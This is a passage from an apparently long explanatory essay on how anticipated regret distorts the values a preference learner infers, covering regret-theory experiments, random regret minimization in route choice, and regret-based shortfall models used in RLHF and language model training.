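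One large experiment suggests the opposite. *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty* (He, 2024) tested both regret theory and salience theory online with 800 people, using a display that guided them to compare the options state by state. The experiment kept the number of states constant to prevent event-splitting. Overall, choices supported both theories, although between 39% and 72% of people violated each main hypothesis. The tests of salience theory are more relevant to the shape of Q, because they measure whether one large difference outweighs the smaller differences that make it up. About 55% of people followed the theory on each of these tests. The tests of regret theory measure whether people give equal weight to equal differences in utility, which someone with a concave Q would also do. The direction of the pairing effect may therefore depend on the task.

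### Correcting in the wrong direction

A developer who worries about regret might use a human model with a convex Q to correct the values a learner infers. This would help with Clara but could make the inferred values less accurate for other people. Suppose Clara, Ana and Dan all value money at face value. Clara has the convex Q described earlier, Ana ignores regret, and Dan's Q is the square root of the gap. For each person, the learner finds the chance of winning 100 that they consider as good as a sure 40, and uses it to estimate what 40 is worth to them on a scale from 0 to 100.

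| | Chance of 100 that matches a sure 40 | Inferred value of 40, no correction | Inferred value of 40, assuming Clara's Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (convex Q) | 32.3% | 32.3 | 40.0 |
| Ana (linear Q) | 40.0% | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Dan (concave Q) | 44.9% | 44.9 | 47.2 |

The correct answer is 40 for all three. The correction fixes Clara's estimate, introduces an error in Ana's and makes Dan's worse. If the groups in the second online experiment are representative, people like Ana are common, some people resemble Dan, and very few resemble Clara. Baillon and colleagues did find a convex Q for most of their students, but they used the trade-off method, which Loewenfeld argues can reward people for exaggerating their answers.

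### Regret that these lotteries may not provoke

Someone who is insensitive to pairing may still feel regret. If regret grows in proportion to the missed amount, Q is linear, and the person will choose as expected utility theory predicts if they always learn both outcomes. They may still pay to avoid learning what they missed. Loewenfeld and Zheng's results are therefore compatible with the feedback effects that Zeelenberg and colleagues found, which require only that people feel less regret when they don't learn what they missed.

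The stakes were also low. Participants earned an average of about 41 yuan in the laboratory and 16 or 17 yuan online, where only one person in three received money for a choice. People might give more weight to a large regret when choosing a house or a medical treatment. Repeated experience may matter too. In 2025 the same researchers registered *Regret sensitivity and repeated decision making*, a study of how sensitivity to regret changes after many choices with feedback.

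Lotteries with identical odds also give participants little reason to blame themselves. Neither choice is better than the other, so a participant who ends up 101 behind was unlucky but not careless. By contrast, a patient who refuses a recommended operation and then gets worse may feel responsible.

Pairing can also matter because of how other people judge a choice. In another experiment from Loewenfeld's thesis, participants chose lotteries on behalf of someone else, who saw both the choice and the result before deciding whether to pay them a bonus. These people tended to reward a choice that happened to beat the alternative, even if its odds were worse. A participant could therefore earn more bonuses by choosing an inferior lottery that usually comes out ahead. Most participants still chose the better lottery, but a learner observing someone who chose the inferior one could mistake fear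 of blame for a concave Q.

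## Measuring utility and regret separately

A correction based on Clara's regret function would distort the values a learner infers for Ana and Dan. To correct for regret properly, a researcher needs each person's own regret function, Q. But every choice depends on both Q and the utility function, u, so either one might explain why someone prefers a sure sum to a gamble.

Bleichrodt and colleagues found a way to measure u without knowing anything about Q, and then to use u to measure Q. They intended it for analysts who advise people on decisions and want utilities free of regret, which they treated as the irrational part of preference. Their 2007 working paper and 2010 article report different experiments. Both measure u in the same way, but they measure Q in different ways, with somewhat different results.

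### Equal steps in utility

The first stage uses the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe introduced in 1996. In the 2007 experiment, students compared two options whose payoffs depended on the same draw.

| | State 1 (probability 1/3) | State 2 (probability 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | €200 | €100 |
| B | x₁ | €40 |

B pays less in state 2, so it has to pay more in state 1 to be worth choosing. The researchers look for the amount x₁ that makes a student indifferent. At that amount, B's advantage in state 1 exactly balances A's advantage in state 2:

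1/3 · Q(u(x₁) − u(200)) = 2/3 · Q(u(100) − u(40)).

Multiplying both sides by three gives the first link of the chain:

Q(u(x₁) − u(200)) = 2 · Q(u(100) − u(40)).

For the second link, the researchers replace A's €200 with x₁ and look for the amount x₂ that makes the student indifferent again:

Q(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) = 2 · Q(u(100) − u(40)).

Nobody knows the value of the right-hand side, but it is the same in both links, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Since Q always increases, two differences in utility can have the same Q only if they are the same size:

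u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(200).

Going from €200 to x₁ is therefore worth as much to the student as going from x₁ to x₂. Three more steps give a sequence of amounts up to x₅, all equally spaced in utility.

The table shows the first few amounts for Clara, Ana and Dan, who all value money at face value but have different regret functions.

| | Sequence of amounts | Size of each step |
|---|---|---|
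| Clara (convex Q) | 200, 287, 374, 460 | 87 |
| Ana (linear Q) | 200, 320, 440, 560 | 120 |
| Dan (concave Q) | 200, 440, 680, 920 | 240 |

Step size depends on Q, but each person's steps are equal, which correctly shows that all three value money linearly. A learner inferred an S-shaped utility curve for Clara from her choices between sure sums and gambles.

The same cancellation works under prospect theory. Someone who misweights the probabilities applies the same weights in both links, so the steps are still equal in utility. A researcher can therefore measure u without first deciding which of these theories explains a person's departures from expected utility.

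Students in the experiment made a series of choices instead of naming an amount, and a computer narrowed down the point at which they switched. For example, a student might choose A when x₁ is €320, B when it is €420, B again at €380 and A at €360, and the computer would record €370.

### Tracing the regret function

The second stage uses these amounts to measure Q. The researchers set the utility of €200 to 0 and the utility of x₅ to 1, so each step is worth 1/5. They also set Q(1/5) to 1, so Q measures the weight of a utility gap relative to a gap of one step.

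In the 2007 experiment, they then offered each student a choice between two new options. A pays €200 with probability p and x₁ otherwise, while B pays x₂ with probability p and €200 otherwise. B is two steps ahead in the first state and one step behind in the second. If the student is indifferent when the probability is p₂, then

p₂ · Q(2/5) = (1 − p₂) · Q(1/5),

and since Q(1/5) is 1,

Q(2/5) = (1 − p₂) / p₂.

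Ana would be indifferent at a 1/3 chance of the larger gain, which gives a Q(2/5) of 2, so a gap of two steps counts twice as much as a gap of one. Clara would be indifferent at 21%, which gives 3.8, and Dan at 41%, which gives 1.4. The next question compares x₃ with x₂ in the same way and gives Q(3/5) = Q(2/5) · (1 − p₃) / p₃. Two more questions complete the curve.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the method on 82 students in Rotterdam, who received €10 each and had a one-in-ten chance of playing one of their choices for real. They excluded 16 students who still chose A when B offered €820 more in the first state, and ten who chose options that were worse by any reasonable standard, which left 56 for the analysis.

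Utility was close to linear for the group. The median amounts were €200, €390, €610, €810, €1,000 and €1,220, each about €200 above the last. Individual students varied more, with concave utility for 29 and convex utility for 11. The regret function was convex for 30 students, concave for 12 and mixed for 14.

| Gap in steps | Median Q | Increase over the previous gap | Q if linear | Q if a student always answered 40% |
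|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.53 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.72 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.93 | 4 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 4.33 | 1.15 | 5 | 5.06 |

The median curve is concave at first and convex after the first step. It supports regret aversion less strongly than the count of 30 to 12 does, because a gap of five steps gets only 4.33 times the weight of a gap of one. Only 15 of the 56 students gave a gap of two steps more than twice the weight of a gap of one.

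One possible explanation is that small gaps do not provoke regret, but the researchers thought it more plausible that students simplified the questions. Each option pays €200 in one state, so students could have ignored that amount and compared a larger prize at one probability with a smaller prize at the other. If they then started from even odds and adjusted too little, their answers would have been too close to 50%.

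Simplification of this kind could also have produced the convex part of the curve. All four median answers were between 40% and 43%. The last column of the table shows what happens if a student answers 40% every time, whatever the amounts. Each answer multiplies Q by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the resulting curve is also concave at first and then convex.

A consistency check gave another reason for doubt. The researchers measured Q(2/5) again with a different pair of options, one of which guaranteed the median student at least €610. The median answer implied a value of about 2.8 instead of 1.5, which would have made the start of the curve convex. The researchers suggested that students had treated the guaranteed amount as a reference point and seen anything less as a loss. If so, loss aversion, which regret theory leaves out, would have affected the measurement of regret.

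### The published experiment

For the 2010 article, Bleichrodt and colleagues stopped using probabilities to measure Q, because random errors in people's answers can create false evidence of regret. In their example, a person's true answer is 70%, which gives a Q of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. An answer of 65% lowers Q to 1.86, while an answer of 75% raises it to 3. Equal errors in both directions therefore leave the average answer unchanged but raise the average Q.

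They instead fixed the probability p and varied an amount of money, z. One option paid x₄ with probability p and €20 otherwise. The other paid x₃ with probability p and z otherwise. The first option is one step ahead in one state, so at the point of indifference

Q(u(z)) = p / (1 − p).

The researchers used probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/5 and 3/4, which correspond to Q values of 1/3, 2/3, 3/2 and 3. They then measured how large a difference in utility had to be to reach each Q value. The 55 participants, students in Barcelona, went through the procedure twice with different amounts. The researchers excluded one who had not understood the tasks.

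| Weight (Q) | Average gap, first measurement | Average gap, second measurement | Gap if Q were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2/3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1 (by definition) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3/2 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Utility was again close to linear, but Q was now convex in both measurements, without the concave start seen in 2007. A gap of 0.34 or 0.40 counted three times as much as a gap of 0.20. The average amounts in these sequences ran only from €20 to €93, so small stakes are unlikely to explain the earlier concave start. The change from probability questions to money questions more likely explains the difference.

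Judging by the area under each student's curve, Q was convex for 37 students and concave for 4 in the first measurement, and convex for 41 and concave for 5 in the second. But the method was poor at identifying which students were more regret-averse, since the correlation between the two measurements of curvature across students was only 0.02. A learner that needed a separate correction for each person could not rely on a single measurement of this kind.

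The researchers also tried to distinguish regret theory from prospect theory, which could explain the same answers by the way people weight probabilities. They asked each student what value of z would make an even chance of x₃ or z as good as an even chance of x₄ or €20. Under regret theory, z should equal x₁ for any Q, because each option is then ahead by one step in one of two equally likely states. Prospect theory predicts this only if people give a 50% chance a weight of one half, and most studies find a lower weight.

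The average answers were close to x₁ in both measurements, at €30.70 compared with €32.20 in the first and €25.90 compared with €26.70 in the second. However, the researchers had already excluded seven students whose answers were too far from x₁, and four more from the first measurement only. The evidence was less clear with everyone included, although the researchers report that stricter or looser limits did not change their conclusions about Q.

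The size of the steps in the second measurement is harder to explain. In the first question, students compared an even chance of €20 or €17 with an even chance of x₁ or €13. Because the two states are equally likely, Q makes no difference, and regret theory requires the gap between x₁ and €20 to be worth as much as the gap between €17 and €13. If utility were linear, x₁ would be €24. The average was €28.50, and the later steps were also about €8 instead of €4. Under regret theory, utility would have to be about twice as steep between €13 and €17 as above €20. Prospect theory could explain the steps with linear utility only if people gave a 50% chance a weight of about one third, but the other 50–50 question implied a weight of 0.47.

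### Exaggeration, replication and prediction

The trade-off method builds each question from earlier answers, and critics have argued that this rewards people for exaggerating. A student who claims to need €500 for x₁, when €390 would be enough, will see a €500 prize in the next question and even larger prizes after that. If the computer then picks one of those questions to pay out, the student could win more money by having exaggerated.

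Bleichrodt and colleagues tested for this by repeating the first question at the end of the utility stage. Students could not have exaggerated strategically the first time, because they could not know that their answer would affect later prizes. If they had worked this out during the stage, their second answer should have been higher. In one measurement the average rose from €34.60 to €37.30, but the increase was not statistically significant and came from a single student. In the other the average fell slightly. Baillon and colleagues ran the same check in their experiment on cycles and also found no sign of exaggeration.

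Because the questions are chained, an early mistake also carries over to later ones. For the 2007 paper, the researchers simulated 1,000 repetitions of the experiment with random errors and found that the median values of Q hardly changed. But when they combined the errors in the way least favourable to convexity, the curve as a whole no longer differed significantly from a straight line.

A larger study gives more reason to doubt that most people have a convex Q. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, followed the 2010 method with 1,004 online workers. One group chose between gambles for real money, and another between gambles for imaginary money. The third group imagined that they had a rare disease and chose between treatments that would give them different numbers of months to live. Attitudes to regret were similar in all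 three groups, even though regret might matter more in health decisions because they are often hard to undo.

The researchers could analyse regret for only 312 workers, after excluding those who misunderstood the task, made choices that could hardly reflect real preferences or gave inconsistent answers about regret. The median answers implied a convex Q in every group, as in the earlier experiments, but the average answers implied a Q that did not differ significantly from a straight line. For individuals, the result depended on how the researchers measured curvature.

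| Measure of curvature | Convex Q | Concave Q | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the whole curve | 181 | 131 | 0 |
| Changes in slope along the curve | 51 | 84 | 177 |

A curve can lie mostly below a straight line, and so count as convex by its area, yet bend the other way in many places. Random errors make this more likely. In the 2010 experiment, most students had a convex Q by either measure.

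Andersson and colleagues doubt that the difference arose because online workers pay less attention than students in a laboratory. They had already excluded careless workers, the results were similar under stricter and looser exclusion rules, and the workers had spent about as long on the survey as students in a pilot. Real payments made no clear difference either. They also point out that participants in both studies received no feedback on their choices, which could have weakened regret, but this cannot explain why the two studies disagree.

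The students in *Regret theory and risk attitudes* were mostly regret-averse, which Andersson and colleagues describe as a replication of the 2010 result. The finding may therefore hold for students who concentrate on the task in a laboratory but not for a broader population. No characteristic that Andersson and colleagues recorded, including age and income, predicted which workers had a convex Q.

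A useful measurement should also predict choices that the researchers did not use to make it, and the 2007 estimates did so to some extent for the Allais paradox. They implied that 54% of students would take the sure €2,400 in the first problem and 64% would take the chance of €2,500 in the second. Kahneman and Tversky had found that 82% and 83% made these choices. Bleichrodt and colleagues expected a weaker effect because all the options in their questions were risky, and departures from expected utility tend to be larger when one option is certain.

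The regret functions that Baillon and colleagues measured predicted preference cycles poorly. The trade-off method is therefore more reliable for measuring utility than regret. Its estimates of u hold under several theories and were close to linear in repeated experiments, but its estimates of Q depend on regret theory being right, change with the type of question and are not very reliable for any one person.

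### Regret without uncertainty

Transport researchers use a different regret model to analyse choices outside the laboratory, such as which route a driver takes to work. Their usual model instead gives each route a utility that is a weighted sum of attributes such as travel time and toll, with the weights estimated from people's choices. Adding random noise makes this a logit model of the same kind as the Bradley-Terry rule.

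Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, proposed an alternative in which people choose the option with the least regret. The regret of choosing option i is

R(i) = Σ ln(1 + e^(β(m) · (x(j, m) − x(i, m)))),

where the sum covers every other option j and every attribute m. Here x(i, m) is option i's value on attribute m, and β(m) is the weight of that attribute. The probability of choosing i is e^(−R(i)) divided by the sum of e^(−R) over all the options.

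If another route is much worse on some attribute, the logarithm is close to zero and adds almost no regret. If the other route is much better, the regret grows roughly in proportion to the difference. A disadvantage on one attribute therefore adds more regret than an equal advantage on another removes, so people who choose this way will tend to avoid options that are very poor on any attribute.

Unlike regret theory, this model has no states or probabilities. The driver knows every travel time and toll in advance, and the regret comes from accepting a slower route to get a lower toll, or the reverse. The attributes replace the states, and their weights replace the probabilities.

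Suppose a driver is choosing among three routes. Each extra minute counts for −0.1 points and each extra euro for −0.5, so being 10 minutes faster or €2 cheaper is worth one point.

| Route | Time | Toll | Total regret | Share of choices, regret model | Share of choices, utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 minutes | €8 | 3.88 | 26% | 33% |
| Middle | 30 minutes | €6 | 3.25 | 48% | 33% |
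| Slow | 40 minutes | €4 | 3.88 | 26% | 33% |

All three routes have the same utility, so the utility model predicts an even split. In the regret model, the fast route is one point behind the middle route on price and two points behind the slow one. These shortfalls add 1.31 and 2.13 to its regret, and its leads on time still add 0.31 and 0.13. The middle route is never more than one point behind another route on price or time, so it has the lowest total regret. This is a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular because it lies between two extremes.

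The effect disappears when there are only two routes. For any number z,

ln(1 + e^z) − ln(1 + e^−z) = z,

so the difference in regret between two options is just the difference in their utilities. Without the slow route, drivers would choose the fast and middle routes equally often. Clara's unusual choices all involved two options, whereas this model departs from ordinary utility only when there are three or more. Someone who collected nothing but pairwise comparisons, as developers often do for reward models, could never tell the two models apart.

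A learner that gives each route a fixed score would fit the choices from the full set by scoring the middle route 0.63 points above the fast one. If roadworks then closed the slow route, the learner would predict that 65% of drivers would take the middle route, when only half would.

### What a better fit shows

Chorus compared the model with the usual linear utility model on four sets of travel choices, some from real trips and some from surveys about hypothetical ones, and found its performance promising. Four years later, Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker (2014), in *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice research*, reviewed 43 comparisons from journal articles and book chapters. Regret models, and hybrids that combine regret with utility, generally outperformed utility models, though mostly by quite small margins. Even so, the models often gave markedly different forecasts of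 market shares.

The regret model and the linear utility model both have one weight per attribute, so extra flexibility cannot explain the regret model's better fit. Hybrid models are more flexible, because researchers can choose which attributes to model with regret and which with utility. The review also covered only published comparisons, and researchers may be less likely to publish a test in which a new model fails.

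Even a large and reliable improvement would not show that drivers feel regret. Minimising R is the same as maximising −R, which describes someone who compares each option with the others and gives its disadvantages more weight than its advantages. That person might choose the middle route because they are loss-averse and treat the other options as reference points, because a middle option is easier to justify, or because they are unsure what a reasonable toll is and use the range of prices as a guide.

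The linear utility model is also easy to beat. If each extra minute in the car bothers drivers more than the last, and each extra euro does too, the middle route may really be the best for them. A linear utility model would miss this, while a regret model might capture some of it by accident. Researchers could check by offering only the fast and middle routes. Drivers with curved utility would still prefer the middle route, whereas the regret model predicts an even split.

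That check would rule out one alternative explanation, but not loss aversion or the appeal of a compromise. Because drivers already know every time and toll, researchers cannot vary the feedback as they did with gambles. To test for regret, they would have to make the travel times uncertain and tell only some drivers in advance that they would later learn how long the other routes had taken.

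## What "regret" means in machine learning models of preference

Machine-learning researchers also build regret into models of choice, and some of these models fit people's answers better than the standard one. In most of this work, "regret" means the amount by which a decision's expected value falls short of the best available decision's, whether or not anyone feels bad about it. Someone can bitterly regret a decision that had the highest expected value, so these models may not solve the problem for a developer worried about commuters like Ben.

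### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

Developers who want to teach a program to drive can show people two short recordings of its behaviour, called segments, and ask which one they prefer. They usually assume that people add up the rewards within each segment and tend to choose the larger sum. If the sums are S₁ and S₂, then

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where a segment leads. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the car about to crash, because only the other one has lost anything so far.

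Their alternative compares each segment with the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best decisions would earn from situation s onwards. Then

shortfall = V(start) − (S + V(end)),

and people tend to prefer the segment with the smaller shortfall:

P(segment 1 over segment 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(shortfall₂ − shortfall₁)).

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 50 for arriving, and gains 1 the first time it reaches each coin on the road. In one segment, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on each. In the other, it makes two moves towards the destination and finds no coins.

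| | Points in the segment | Moves left | Best total from there | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0 | 7 | 43 | 45 − (0 + 43) = 2 |
| Direct | −2 | 3 | 47 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |

People will choose the direct segment only 12% of the time if they compare sums, but 88% of the time if they compare shortfalls.

The formula needs a change when actions have uncertain results, because a good decision can then turn out badly. Let V(s, a) be the expected total after taking action a in situation s and making the best decisions from then on. Knox and colleagues add up the differences over the whole segment:

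shortfall = Σ (V(s) − V(s, a)).

Machine-learning papers usually write V(s, a) as Q, but this Q is unrelated to the regret function. Since V(s, a) is an average over all possible outcomes, an action's shortfall does not depend on which outcome occurs.

### A lottery ticket that happens to win

Suppose a lottery ticket costs €2 and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying €100, so buying it loses €1 on average. Everyone hears the result, including people who turned the ticket down.

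| | Money gained | Shortfall | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, and the ticket wins | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| Buys, and the ticket loses | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Does not buy, and it would have won | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Does not buy, and it would have lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how much better the forgone outcome was than the actual one, and the emotion of regret depends on this difference. The winner made a mistake by the machine-learning measure but has nothing to regret. Someone who turned down the winning ticket decided correctly by that measure but may regret it for years, as may a Dutch resident who had no Postcode Lottery ticket when all the neighbours won.

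Knox and colleagues state that their model assumes people judge the decision and disregard the luck. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the luck, depending on their training and on how the researcher presents the choice.

The shortfall model therefore doesn't remove the confound. By Ben's own values, driving is worth 9.3 on average and the train 9, so driving has no shortfall, even on a day when he gets stuck, and taking the train has a shortfall of 0.3. Ben still takes the train on most days. A learner using this model would try to explain his choices by adjusting its estimate of his values. Both options start from the same situation, so V(s) cancels out and the difference between their shortfalls is the difference between their expected values. The learner would infer that Ben values a jam at −2, as it did with the Boltzmann rule.

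Applying a curved function, such as a convex Q, to the shortfall would not fix this. The shortfall is already an average over the states, so no function of it can distinguish one large possible regret from several small ones.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also preferred the shortfall for a mathematical reason. They call a human model identifiable if unlimited comparisons, covering every possible pair of segments, would lead the learner to a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They prove that the shortfall model is identifiable. A segment has zero shortfall only if every decision in it was optimal, so the optimal segments rank highest. A learner that reproduces all the comparisons must rank the same segments highest, and those segments show which actions are best in every situation.

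Summed reward can fail this test. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. People who always prefer the larger sum will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss with either prize, so their answers cannot show whether the program should gamble. Occasional mistakes would help the learner, because their frequency would indicate the size of the difference in reward. Under the usual model of noise, people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

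Noise does not help in tasks whose length can vary. If the van earned 2 more points for every move, the sums for two segments of equal length would rise equally, so comparisons between them would stay the same. But the van would then gain a point per move and would score highest by never arriving.

The theorem holds only if people answer as the model assumes. With a prize of 11, they would have to prefer a segment in which the program gambles and loses 10 to one in which it plays safe and loses nothing. The theorem also does not prevent the error about Ben, whose choices come from something other than shortfalls and noise.

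### Answers from real people

To test the model, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

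The average log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the answers people chose, was 0.57 for the shortfall model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the chosen answers. The shortfall model fit clearly better than summed reward, but it still left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

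Learners that used the shortfall also needed less data. When the researchers divided the comparisons into 20 or more small sets, these learners produced near-optimal driving more often than learners that used summed reward. With larger sets, both kinds always did. The summed-reward learner did so only because the researchers had collected extra comparisons to help it. Without them, it drove worse than a program that moved at random.

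This is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads, but we can learn little from it about luck or emotion. Every move in the game had a predictable result, so the shortfall was the number of points the van had missed. The people comparing the segments had not chosen either route, so they had no decision of their own to regret.

For chatbots, the choice between the two models may make no practical difference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the usual method, which learns a score for each response to a prompt and trains the chatbot to give high-scoring responses. Developers can interpret the score as an immediate reward if they assume that the rest of the conversation does not matter. Without that assumption, they can interpret it as a measure of how little the response falls short of the best one. The highest-scoring response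 is the same under either interpretation. Reinterpreting the scores would also not remove any effect that the raters' anticipated regret had on them.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) addressed the mismatch by trying to make people answer as an existing model assumes, rather than looking for a better human model. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for using people's judgements to train programs.

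The experiments used the delivery game again. In one, people saw each segment's score or its shortfall, labelled "opportunity cost", beside the recording. In another, they learned to work out one of these quantities and practised with feedback. The mildest intervention changed only the question. The neutral version was which path people preferred, and the alternatives were which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

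| Intervention | People per group | Significant shift towards summed reward? | Significant shift towards the shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | about 40 | yes | yes |
| Training | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Changing the question | 9 | yes, but small | no |

In most cases, learners trained on the new answers also learned to drive near-optimally more often. The researchers suspect that the shortfall training failed to carry over to a new game because the calculation tired people out, not because they disliked the rule. In the original training experiment, people who had learned to compare shortfalls rated their agreement with the method at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who had learned to compare sums.

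For the 2026 version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added an experiment that separated good decisions from good luck. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, a risk worth taking only when it was far from the destination. Ten people answered the question about decision-making. Another ten answered a question about which path they would prefer to start with, meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Compared with ten people who answered the neutral question, neither group moved significantly towards the model its question was meant to encourage. The second question unexpectedly moved people towards judging the decision.

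All of these interventions concern the shortfall. They don't change how much of the emotion enters the learned reward, because participants had little reason to feel it. The researchers set the value of every coin and sheep, and they paid participants a fixed fee of between $3.75 and $7.50 regardless of their answers. Asking about good decision-making might discourage people from judging by luck, so it might also weaken the influence of regret in a task with real stakes, but these experiments did not test that.

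Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answers. Comparisons of summed reward would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and comparisons of shortfalls would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner could infer more from both than from either alone. Neither would capture how a person feels on hearing that the ticket they refused has won.

### Regret in the training of language models

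Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, come closer to the psychological meaning of regret. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by anticipating where it will lead and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead, citing psychological research on such counterfactual comparisons. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), trains language models on this basis.

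The formula, however, measures only a shortfall in value. For each step of a response, it takes the value of the best way to continue and subtracts the value of taking that step and then continuing as the model that wrote the response would. Anticipation here means predicting the rest of the response, and the counterfactual is the best response the model could have written. Each new piece of text is added to the text before it with no element of chance, so a rejected option can't turn out better through luck.

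RePO includes the shortfall in its training objective. One part of the formula makes preferred responses more likely relative to the original model, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other part accounts for how far the model that wrote a response would depart from the best behaviour in later steps. In *Policy-Labeled Preference Learning*, Cho and colleagues (2025) had developed this approach for simulated control tasks, where a learner might otherwise confuse the effects of poor decisions with those of chance. A language model trained with RePO learns to avoid steps that make a response worse, but it does not acquire a person's aversion to regret.

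People's anticipated regret also did not enter the training data directly. The conference abstract of *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes some of the datasets as human-annotated, but according to the full paper, another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored the responses for about 16,000 comparisons. For mathematics, the researchers checked answers against known solutions. Language models also judged the quality of the trained models' ordinary responses.

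RePO usually did better than DPO, but not consistently better than KTO, a method based on prospect theory. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, KTO scored 63.9% on Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult prompts, while RePO scored 60.1%. KTO also solved more problems on the MATH benchmark, 67.4% to 65.5%. With the smaller model, the two scored almost the same on MATH. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO, which may have given it an advantage. Even a decisive win for RePO would show only that the shortfall is a useful training signal, and would leave open whether it describes what people feel.

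*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses "regret" in yet another sense, to score the learner's mistakes. Its "action regret" is the gap in value between the action a simulated user would choose and the one the learner picks. Some of these users treated risk as prospect theory describes. For them, a learner that assumed expected utility kept making larger errors than one that allowed for prospect theory, even with more data, probably because it mistook their attitude to risk for part of their values. A learner that overlooked the emotion of regret would make the same kind of mistake, although the simulation did not include that emotion.

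### Which training data could carry anticipated regret

People have most reason to anticipate regret when they will live with the outcome of a choice and do not yet know how each option will turn out. They must also expect to learn what the rejected option would have brought, or at least be able to imagine it. The table applies these conditions to common kinds of training data. Its entries are inferred from how people produce each kind, because no study appears to have compared anticipated regret across them.

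| Kind of data | Does the person live with the outcome? | What is hidden at the time? | Will they learn what they missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons of two chatbot responses | no | little | both texts are already visible |
| Paid comparisons of two recorded routes | no | little | both routes are already visible |
| Demonstrations, such as a driver's own trips | yes | traffic, accidents | sometimes |
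| Purchases | yes | quality, later prices | sometimes |
| Buying and selling shares | yes | future prices | usually |
| Choosing a medical treatment | yes | the patient's response | rarely |

Paid raters therefore seem the least likely to be influenced by regret, with some exceptions. If an employer checks answers against a hidden key and dismisses raters who miss too many, a rater has something to lose and cannot know the result in advance. A rater who compares two responses to a question about surgery might also imagine being the patient and prefer the more cautious advice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. This distortion is different from regret, but it shows that raters sometimes think about more than the two options in front of them.

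Inverse reinforcement learning often relies on demonstrations, where people have much more reason to anticipate regret. A driver who takes the motorway may hear on the radio that the other road was clear. A shopper may visit a friend and see a product they rejected. Inman and Zeelenberg found that the prospect of such feedback changed which products people chose.

Financial and medical choices both have high stakes, but they differ in feedback. An investor who sells a share can look up its price afterwards, while a patient who has an operation never finds out how they would have done without it. If regret depended only on feedback, it would distort records of share sales more than records of operations, but patients may still imagine the alternative vividly, and they may blame themselves more.

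Vaccination lies in between, because someone who refuses a vaccine and falls ill has a fair idea of what they gave up. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) applies Loomes and Sugden's theory to this decision. Unlike the shortfall models, its model includes the emotion of regret, as a loss of utility for people who chose the worse option. The paper justifies this with the finding that anticipated regret predicts vaccination more reliably than perceived risk does. If regret drives the decision, a learner that allows only for values and noise could overestimate from vaccination records how much people mind the disease. But people who dread a disease will also expect to regret catching it, so the finding does not show that regret is a separate motive.

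A developer who combines several kinds of data could get inconsistent values for the same person. If Ben compared recordings of other people's commutes for a fixed fee, he would probably score a jam at 3, but his own journeys imply a score of −2. A learner trained on both would estimate a score between the two, which would match neither what a jam is worth to him nor how he travels to work.

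## How a reward learner could separate regret from values

A learner that could separate regret from values would give a traffic jam the same score, 3, whether it learned from Ben's own journeys or from his comparisons of other people's commutes. It would need a model of human choice that includes regret, and evidence that would differ if the person felt no regret.

### Two people who take the same gamble

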